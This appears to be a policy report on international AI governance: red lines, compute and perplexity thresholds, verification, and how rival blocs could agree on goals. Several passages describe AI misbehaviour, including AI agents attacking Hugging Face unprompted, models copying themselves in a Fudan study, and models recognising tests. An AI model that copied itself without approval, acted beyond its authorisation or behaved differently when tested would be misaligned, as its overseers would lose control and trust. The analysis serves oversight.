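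## Red lines, thresholds and what can be verified

Countries with different goals for a slowdown might still agree on a few things no AI system should ever do. A red line is an AI behaviour, capability or use that the parties agree must never occur or be allowed. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, as saying that nations still unsure what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

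This hope has some precedent. The United States and China both belong to the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons, although they agree on little else about armaments. A ban leaves each country free to pursue its own aims in every other way, so countries give up less by signing. But the treaty names the chemicals it controls and provides for inspectors to look for them, while red lines for AI have so far been much less exact.

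### Limits on use, behaviour and capability

A red line can limit what people do with AI, what an AI system does by itself, or what it is able to do. For cyberattacks, a limit on use might forbid governments from using AI agents to attack hospitals. A limit on behaviour might forbid an agent from entering any computer its operator has not told it to test. A limit on capability might forbid developers from building a model that could break into a well-defended power grid without human help.

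The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would have broken only the limit on behaviour. Nobody ordered the attack, so it was not a forbidden use, and breaking into a software company does not prove that a model could bring down a power grid.

Officials would also have to enforce each kind of limit differently. Limits on use would require monitoring people, limits on behaviour would require monitoring running AI systems, of which there may be millions, and limits on capability would require testing models, preferably before they are deployed.

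Limits on capability are the hardest to accept, because a model that can find a flaw in a power grid's software can also help engineers repair it. Many companies and lawmakers therefore prefer a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which specified duties or limits begin. A model above the threshold might need stronger protection against theft, for example, but its developer could still sell it.

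A company may find it hard to say when it has crossed even a threshold it wrote itself. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told American regulators it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, since one is about the company and the other about a single model. But a treaty restricting "any company above the threshold" would have applied to Anthropic that week, while one restricting "any model above the threshold" would not have.

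### What came of the main attempts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, took place in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing, the participants proposed five red lines. AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or mislead their developers about whether they could do any of these things.

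IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would make developers responsible for showing, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. It also calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

No government has adopted the five red lines. Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu, promised at the Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. These thresholds are similar to red lines, but each company sets its own. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash first met in 1957, and the earliest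 treaty that the article links to it dates from 1963, so it is probably too early to call IDAIS a failure.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The organisers offered examples of red lines but endorsed none, so that people with different views could sign. This suggests that it is easier to agree that there should be red lines than to agree on which ones to adopt.

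With less than a month left before the campaign's deadline, governments have reached no such agreement. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November the head of the United Nations asked countries to put safeguards in place within a year. That period would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* notes that the UN's Global Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027.

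The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine countries and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, comes nearest to what the campaign wanted. In it, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also promise a common framework for testing frontier models, and developers acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards out of open-weight models. But the declaration forbids no capability or behaviour outright. The signatories include France, Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI.

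In a November 2024 statement, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the only one of these red lines that both governments have put in writing. The White House's summary of the meeting contains no promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, although *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the two countries agreed to this as well. An AI system could still interpret the radar data for a president with ten minutes to decide, and this would be consistent with the statement as long as a human made the decision.

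The statement did not set up inspections or a follow-up body. It may have contributed to the broader understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced at Shenzhen two years later.

### A ban on self-copying

IDAIS's red line on copying ought to be one of the easiest to turn into a rule, because hardly anyone wants AI systems to multiply out of control. The simplest rule would forbid any AI system from copying itself without human approval.

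An official would first need to know what counts as copying. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters. Companies duplicate this file all the time to serve more customers, and an agent may start a dozen helpers that run on the same model. A rule against all such copying would ban ordinary use. People fear a copy that the developer cannot switch off, so the rule could define copying as causing the parameters to run on a computer outside the developer's control.

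This definition has gaps. An agent could send its notes and instructions to another company's model, which would carry on the work even though no parameters had moved. It could also train a successor. The IDAIS statement covers new systems of similar or greater ability, but frontier companies already use AI to help build the next generation and plan to do so more. They would accept a ban on runaway copies far more readily than a ban on unsupervised successors.

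A rule against AI models copying themselves without human approval must also define approval. An engineer who clicks "allow" 300 times a day is not really deciding whether each copy should be made. The rule could require a named employee to approve each copy in advance, knowing where it will run and for how long. That would work for a closed model, but anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and run it where Moonshot has no control. If the user's approval is enough, a criminal can tell the model to spread from one computer to the next without breaking the rule. Accepting only Moonshot's approval would force every user to ask permission, and the model would no longer be open.

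IDAIS wanted AI systems to be unable to copy themselves without approval, while the simple version only forbids them from doing so. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two downloadable models had made working copies of themselves, one in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten. Both models would breach the IDAIS version, and nobody can recall them, but they would not breach the simple version, because the researchers had told them to make the copies.

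Testing for the behaviour is fairly simple in principle. Testers could put an agent in a sealed network with a rented server within reach, give it a task that a second copy would help it finish, and see what it does. If it makes no unapproved copy in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. If customers run the model a million times a day in similar conditions, a rate of one in 100,000 means ten unapproved copies a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials. The calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is increasingly doubtful because newer models often recognise a test.

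Somebody must also decide whether a breach has occurred. IDAIS wants developers to demonstrate safety "convincingly", but does not settle whom they have to convince. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and China would hardly let an American institute pass judgement on Moonshot. That probably leaves each government to judge its own companies. A rule that survives all this might read:

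> A developer must prevent its frontier models from running copies of their own parameters on computers outside the developer's control, unless a named employee has approved the copy in advance. The testing institute of the developer's country decides whether a breach has occurred.

This rule is clear enough to apply, but it doesn't cover successors. It would also make Moonshot responsible for every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 that spread by itself, which no developer of open models could accept. Exempting open models would leave out the models that are easiest to copy. Finally, the US and Chinese governments would each have to take the other's word for what happens in the other country's laboratories.

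So the consensus fails on open models, automated research and foreign judges, even though everyone could have signed the slogan. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva centre for security policy, is more hopeful. It argues that the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. But it describes the last, which includes self-copying, as the most debated and the hardest to define.

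### Why a limit has to be checkable

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A frightened government may refuse a limit that its rival could break in secret, as the earlier calculation showed. It may also refuse inspections that would reveal too much.

This second worry adds a term *s*, the value of the secrets that inspectors would learn. With the same invented figures as before, the government accepts if the harm avoided, 5, is more than 3 + 6*p* + *s*. Here 3 is the loss at home, 6 is the loss if the rival cheats and *p* is the chance that it does.

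| Inspections | Chance of cheating (*p*) | Secrets lost (*s*) | Total cost | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 | No |
| Light | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 4.7 | Yes |
| Thorough | 0.05 | 2 | 3 + 0.3 + 2 = 5.3 | No |

An agreement fails if it allows too little inspection or requires too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. For some goals there may be no level of inspection that both sides can accept, and negotiators then have to choose a different goal.

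Secrecy already limits what outsiders can verify within one country. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust it for much of the reasoning. A Chinese inspector would have to see the same evidence to reach the same conclusions, and would then know the confidential information that Anthropic had kept out of the published report.

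Governments sometimes accept a limit even though they cannot check whether others are keeping it. The United States and China have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither can inspect the other's launch procedures, but each has its own reason to keep the promise, because a government that let a machine start a nuclear war would endanger itself. A limit on frontier AI is different because a government might gain a great deal by breaking it.

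### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall's group asked which kinds of technical safety research rivals could share without too much danger. Its 22 members include Segerie and Yoshua Bengio. They considered four ways in which joint research could backfire:

- It might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival more than oneself.
- It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
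- It might give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then judged four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Why it is useful to share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Both sides trust a tool that they built together | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems, or one side builds in a way to fake compliance |
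| Protocols and good practice | Mostly writes down what both sides already know | A country steers the standards to favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Makes research compatible and spreads its cost | The same computers and software can help build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Lets countries compare and reuse test results | Tests reveal how to get more out of a model, or what a country knows about weapons |

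Verification and protocols came out best. Verifying a claim usually means confirming something a party has already declared, such as how much computing power it used, which teaches the other side little about building better AI. An evaluation, by contrast, is meant to discover what a model can do, and its methods can be valuable in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of testers telling a model to "think step by step" to see it at its best, an instruction that also improves the model's performance for anyone else.

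Protocols are safe because countries can agree on them without disclosing anything about their models. For example, two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident. Such a definition would be useful for the incident channel that the United States and China promised each other in September.

The study has limits, which its authors mostly acknowledge. The ratings are their own judgements and compare only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, so an area could be very safe to share because nothing important depends on it. The authors do not advise against joint work on infrastructure and evaluations, and some of it looks harmless to them, such as tests for false or biased answers.

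History gives their conclusion some support. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. The limit came from a 1974 treaty, which came into force in 1990 once both sides accepted the methods. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so that each could see tanks but not read documents. Similarly, an inspector could carry a device that reports only whether a data centre has exceeded its limit, if engineers can build one that neither side can fool. Such devices are still at an early stage.

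### How climate negotiators got a number

Climate negotiators began with a goal as vague as "safe AI". In the 1992 climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they didn't define "dangerous". In Cancún in 2010 they agreed to hold warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. In Paris in 2015 they changed this to "well below 2°C" and promised to try to stay within 1.5°C. Small island states had demanded the 1.5°C limit because they expected 2°C of warming to put much of their land under water.

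Governments chose the 2°C limit after scientists described what would happen at different temperatures. The scientists had not found that warming became dangerous at that point. Three properties of average global temperature made the choice possible. Separate groups in different countries can measure it and get nearly the same answer. Many kinds of damage get worse as it rises, so a country worried about drought and a country worried about floods can use the same figure. Warming is also roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so scientists can convert a temperature limit into an estimate of how much fuel can be burned.

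The 1.5°C goal did not settle who should cut emissions or by how much, and each country still chooses its own target under the Paris agreement. But governments can at least see that they are failing, since 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times.

AI has no comparable measure. Tests of ability go out of date as models learn to pass them, and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of whether a model will obey its operator. Fraud, unemployment and loss of control do not all rise with one quantity. Companies also own the best data and can hide the ability of a model they have not released, whereas nobody could have hidden the warming of the planet.

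### Training compute as a measure

Training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, looks like the closest equivalent to a temperature target in climate policy. It is a single number, and inspectors could plausibly detect the training of a frontier model because it requires so many chips and so much electricity. GCSP's piece reports that South Korean and Chinese rules both use a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations. It endorses an international range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with evidence of unusual ability and reviewed as algorithms improve.

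Five months later that band already looks too high. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many recent gains came from better algorithms. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, the same figure as in the European Union's AI Act.

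Lowering a training-compute threshold would help for a while. MIRI's treaty paper cited an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the factor could be ten or more. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years. At a factor of ten, the same drop would take one year. A government that lowers its threshold tenfold would therefore have to lower it again in about one or two years.

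Each reduction in the threshold also brings in more companies. The Trump adviser David Sacks objected in October that a bill with a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection has some merit, although Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers and Anthropic expects it to cover more of its own models. A fixed threshold can miss an efficient company's best model while covering a start-up's inefficient one.

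*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that many proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring large data centres and assume that smaller ones cannot train anything dangerous. If fewer than 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, that assumption may fail soon. Another commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. This is correct, but if algorithms keep improving, it only postpones the problem.

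Inspectors could instead look at how a company uses all its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses for research to make AI more capable from 64% to 19%, and uses the rest mostly to serve customers. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. Better algorithms would not make such a cap obsolete as quickly, because it limits the experiments that researchers need to find them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how the company divides its computing power, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well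 people oversee its agents.

### Prediction error as a measure

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring something closer to ability. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Log-perplexity is the model's average error on text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all *N* tokens,

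where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5, although this shows competitors where the company stands. He wants developers to agree on common limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a score of about 0.68 to 0.70, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times faster.

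So the measure reflects the recent acceleration and, unlike training compute, accounts for better algorithms. But it is still far less reliable than a thermometer. Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same sentence equally well, with a total error of 14. If one company splits the sentence into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their models score 0.70 and 0.56, and the second looks much more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare a set of text for everyone to use.

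A harder problem is that a limit on pretraining error would not restrict progress made in later stages of training. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training rewards its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error, but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the published scores that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

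No one can say what a given score means for safety either. Climate scientists, by contrast, could tell governments roughly what 2°C of warming would do to coral reefs. Pachocki writes that he does not know what the new capabilities will be, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

### If the checkable rule is the wrong one

Negotiators who accept only what they can verify may end up with a rule that is easy to check but doesn't serve its purpose. GCSP's piece recommends that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as several laws already require in some form. If the 72 hours start when the company discovers the incident, OpenAI would have met the deadline in July, although the attack on Hugging Face had begun eight days before its staff found the agents.

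A partial limit can also push people toward whatever it leaves out. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit warheads, which satellites could not see, and both sides added thousands by putting several on each missile. In AI, a company barred from improving its pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's own examination of the idea, lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on pretraining error. Lorica reports that one of the company's concerns is the incentive to shift toward reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

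Larsen and colleagues raise similar objections but still support a limit on pretraining error. Companies could game it, for example with a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad score but might be extremely capable. They could also save up better algorithms for later, as in any slowdown. But auditors would probably notice blatant tricks, and the companies could amend the standard. The limit misses later stages of training, which makes it incomplete but harmful only if it displaces something better. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on both developing and deploying frontier AI.

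The reply is convincing when the alternative is no limit at all, and when the parties keep extending the limit to cover what it missed. It is weaker if the limit drives companies toward methods more dangerous than the ones it restricts, or if the parties use it as an excuse to do nothing more. In the missile talks, the two countries eventually dealt with the gap in 1991, when they agreed to limit warheads as well, with inspectors on each other's bases. That took them 19 years, whereas a compute threshold for AI may need revising after one or two.

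## Whether conflicting priorities can be combined in one goal

If a compute threshold needs revising every year or two, somebody must have the authority to revise it. That person or body will have to weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of losing control of AI, and both against the needs of countries that have hardly any AI. The result will depend a good deal on who takes part in the decision.

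### Who should have a say

The simplest choice of parties is the United States and China, which would lead the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Other countries with real influence over AI development could join its council later, but Scher's group argues that an agreement with few parties can respond faster. If each government independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed change, two governments will both accept it 81% of the time, but twenty will all accept it only 12% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the chance of agreement might fall less sharply as parties are added, but each added party could still reject the change.

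A small group can also contain the countries whose decisions matter most. If the United States and China limit training runs, most frontier development slows down, whereas a limit in Indonesia would change very little. But *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which compares a summit for every country with one for the leaders in AI, acknowledges that deciding which countries count as "AI-leading" is not straightforward. The Netherlands, for example, has no frontier company, but a Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

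The first argument for wide membership is fairness, since people everywhere would suffer from a catastrophe. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a United Nations count in which only seven countries belonged to all seven major initiatives on governing AI, and 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) also finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from poorer regions in the early summits, although it describes India's turn as host as a good sign.

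*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that effectiveness may be a stronger argument for broad membership than fairness, because people who want to avoid the rules can move to a country that has none, as with terrorism and cyberattacks. Scher's group accepts this and wants its treaty to cover every country eventually. The two camps therefore disagree less about which countries should ultimately belong than about which should write the rules before the others join.

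That matters because the choice of members partly determines the goal. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 international bodies and agreements on AI by how much they emphasise certain principles:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The European Union's AI Act scored −2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, and China's proposed organisation +2. Bodies that admit only countries with shared values tended to favour rights and safety, while those open to any state were more willing to put sovereignty and development first. Guey and colleagues see a trade-off between broad membership and agreement on values. The pattern is suggestive at best, because they chose only 15 cases and scored the Chinese organisation from its founding statements before it existed.

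A seat in negotiations does not guarantee influence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important work. It also finds that states make the decisive choices, even where companies and campaigners also take part. Companies will still influence any agreement, even without a vote, because of the evidence they hold.

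The public may want something different from all of these. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Their president had rejected a slowdown. The polls each used different wording, however, and someone who says AI is moving too fast may want pacing, a pause or just fewer faulty products.

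### A citizens' assembly for the world

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objects that experts keep planning for society without asking the people in it. She proposes that AI companies first use their chatbots to ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have more than 900 million monthly users, and AI models could condense the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online.

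In the last stage, citizens' assemblies in every country would feed into a global one, which the UN could convene. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually picked by lot, who hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. Ireland has used them on several questions, including abortion. The global assembly could approve, amend or replace the draft.

No government would have to obey the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She admits that many countries that endorsed the declaration violate it, but she thinks such a norm is better than none.

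The first stage is technically feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. But chatbot users are not representative of humanity, and none of the three companies has officially offered its chatbot in mainland China. Landemore also mentions an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values of some AI models are more secular or individualist than those of any society. Such a model could easily distort people's answers when summarising them.

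In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, give an assembly a more specific job. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 2 and a failed hunt 0, a hunter should stay when he thinks the chance that the others will stay is above 50%. In the AI race, the stag is a shared slowdown and the hare is a temporary lead, so each racer needs assurance that the others will slow down too. Landemore and Tang think this requires both inspections and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators hired by the companies could not reassure a rival government, but an assembly independent of companies and governments might.

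The comparison works only if each side would rather slow down together than win. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins suggests he would rather win. If so, proof that China had slowed down would only make the race easier for him. The witness would also be hard to assemble, because about one in six people in the world is Chinese, and nobody could choose Chinese participants by lot without the Chinese government's permission.

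*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that a citizens' assembly is poorly suited to working out the technical causes of an incident or choosing an emergency response. It would be better suited to setting limits in advance, such as how much risk people will accept in return for faster medical research. *Architecture Without an Architect?* expresses doubt that "we, the peoples" can govern AI at all.

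### Safety as a global public good

Economists have another way of deciding who needs to take part, which is to ask whether something is a public good. A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily be shut out. Clean air is the usual example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led study, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask whether AI safety fits this description worldwide. In many ways it does. If a company stops its AI agents from spreading across the internet, everyone is safer, including people who paid nothing towards it. Countries, like companies, are therefore tempted to let somebody else pay.

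The Oxford group distinguishes three ways separate efforts can combine to produce a public good. Suppose three countries put 9, 6 and 2 units of effort into safety.

| How efforts combine | Example in AI | Safety achieved | If the third country raises its effort from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | Shared standards for testing models | 9 + 6 + 2 = 17 | 18 |
| The weakest link decides | Basic safeguards wherever people develop or use AI | 2 | 3 |
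| The best shot decides | A breakthrough in proving that software is safe | 9 | 9 |

Two rich countries could make a breakthrough in AI safety by themselves and give it to everyone else, but they could not provide basic safeguards in a hundred other countries, however much they spent at home. So the case for a small group is strong for some parts of AI safety and weak for others.

A great power may also pay the whole cost of safety itself if it expects to gain more than it spends. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Other countries would benefit too, but the great power could write the standards to suit itself and would have no duty to consult anyone.

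Blomquist and colleagues are fairly cautious about the idea. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could make it easier for the few leading developers to avoid theirs. Poorer countries may also suspect that safety rules will hold back their development, as they suspected climate rules would. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries were to do more.

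The study lists seven candidates for the public good that AI safety would provide, including controllable AI systems, shared scientific knowledge, equal capacity to develop AI, and human agency, which means people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't settle on a definition. Governments could all agree that AI safety is a global public good and still disagree about what to provide first.

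### A vote with no winner

Three hypothetical blocs of countries must choose one goal from misuse controls (M), pacing (P) and shared access to AI (D, for development). Bloc A worries about criminals, so it ranks the goals M, P, D. Bloc B fears losing control of AI and ranks them P, D, M. Bloc C fears being left behind and ranks them D, M, P. The chair proposes choosing by majority vote, two goals at a time.

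| Vote | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M against P | M | P | M | M, by 2 to 1 |
| P against D | P | P | D | P, by 2 to 1 |
| D against M | M | D | D | D, by 2 to 1 |

A majority prefers misuse controls to pacing, pacing to shared access, and shared access to misuse controls, so whichever goal is chosen, a majority prefers another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The group as a whole has no consistent preference, even though no bloc is confused or dishonest.

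The chair can exploit this. If the blocs first vote on M against P and then put the winner against D, D wins. If they start with P against D, M wins, and if they start with D against M, P wins. The goal left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda effectively picks the result. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) mentions the same danger in courts and other bodies whose members all want their own reasoning to become law.

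Cycles are not inevitable. If Bloc C decided that pacing was a little better than misuse controls, its ranking would become D, P, M, and pacing would beat both of the others. With three blocs and three goals, there is always a winner if at least one goal is nobody's last choice. Making a goal less objectionable to its opponents can therefore be more useful than making it more attractive to its supporters.

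### Why consent changes the problem

Governments usually make treaties by consent rather than majority vote, and a treaty generally cannot bind a state that refuses to sign. Every proposal therefore has to appeal to governments more than a fourth option, which is no agreement.

Suppose that, compared with no agreement, each bloc gains 4 from its first choice, gains 1 from its second, and loses 2 from its third.

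| Goal | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse controls (M) | +4 | −2 | +1 | Bloc B |
| Pacing (P) | +1 | +4 | −2 | Bloc C |
| Shared access (D) | −2 | +1 | +4 | Bloc A |

Each goal would help two of the three blocs, but none meets the requirement that every bloc prefer it to no agreement. Two willing blocs could sign without the third, and for some purposes that would be enough. But a two-bloc agreement would be nearly useless for pacing AI development if the third bloc contained a frontier company.

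Now suppose that, after a wave of AI-assisted fraud, Bloc B decides that misuse controls are slightly better than nothing. M is then the only goal that all three can sign, although B and C both still prefer D. Requiring everyone's consent can break the cycle, but the result is a goal that the most reluctant party can tolerate, which may be no party's first choice.

### "Human control" as a minimum or a trade

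Negotiators have at least four ways of dealing with such a deadlock. The phrase "human control" is a good test of them because it has several meanings and the US and Chinese governments have both used similar language. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper alone applies it to weapons that choose their own targets, the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and advanced AI that people can no longer stop. The Oxford group's term "human agency" also covers freedom from automated oppression. A surveillance system that officials can switch off at any time is under human control in one sense, but the people it watches have lost some control over their lives.

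One approach is to keep only what every party already accepts. For "human control", that is probably the promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This promise is worth having, but hardly any AI company will ever face the situation it covers.

Even fairly friendly governments can end up with a very small common minimum. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that they have set up similar institutions but have mostly not placed binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Ten of the twenty address incident reporting, but most of those name a recipient for reports without setting a deadline or a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions in all the documents include both a deadline and a consequence. A minimum that these governments could accept today would therefore require little of developers.

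Another approach is to trade one issue for another. In the example, an agreement that includes M, P and D gives each bloc 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, so all of them should sign. An agreement that leaves out any one of these goals gives one bloc −1, and that bloc would refuse. A single agreement on all three goals can therefore succeed even if separate agreements on each would fail.

Negotiators could trade different kinds of human control. The countries with frontier companies might let inspectors check that developers can shut down their agents, which Bloc B wants most. They might also promise Bloc C models that a hospital can run without a foreign company being able to cut off access. In return, Bloc C would police AI-assisted crime on its territory, as Bloc A wants.

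A trade is vulnerable because the parties rarely deliver everything at once. If misuse controls and pacing come first, Bloc A will already have gained 5 and will lose 2 when it provides shared access, so it has a strong incentive to delay. Under the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Many of them still complain that the nuclear powers have not delivered what they promised.

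Adding the three goals together also requires that they don't interfere with one another, but handing out powerful models could undo some of the misuse controls. Some people will refuse to trade one goal for another. A European legislator who considers freedom from mass surveillance a right is unlikely to give it up for better inspections in California.

### Vague words and shared rules

Negotiators can also choose words that each side can interpret in its own way. For example, "AI must always remain under human control" would appeal to nearly every government, but they would disagree about how to apply it. If one engineer supervises a thousand AI agents and can stop any of them, but has no time to read what they are doing, governments will disagree about whether those agents are under human control.

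Diplomats often use vague wording on purpose. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text left open whether this meant all of them, which helped the resolution pass unanimously, and people have argued about it ever since. National laws can be just as vague. Sunstein gives the example of American legislators who tell an agency to write "feasible" or "reasonable" regulations and leave it to work out the details. But a national agency can issue a ruling that companies must follow, while no international body can impose a definition of human control on the United States and China.

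A vague goal is still useful if the parties intend to replace it with a specific one. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study and protect the ozone layer without promising specific cuts in the chemicals that deplete it. Two years later, they agreed on cuts in Montreal. Climate negotiators took much longer to put a number on "dangerous" warming.

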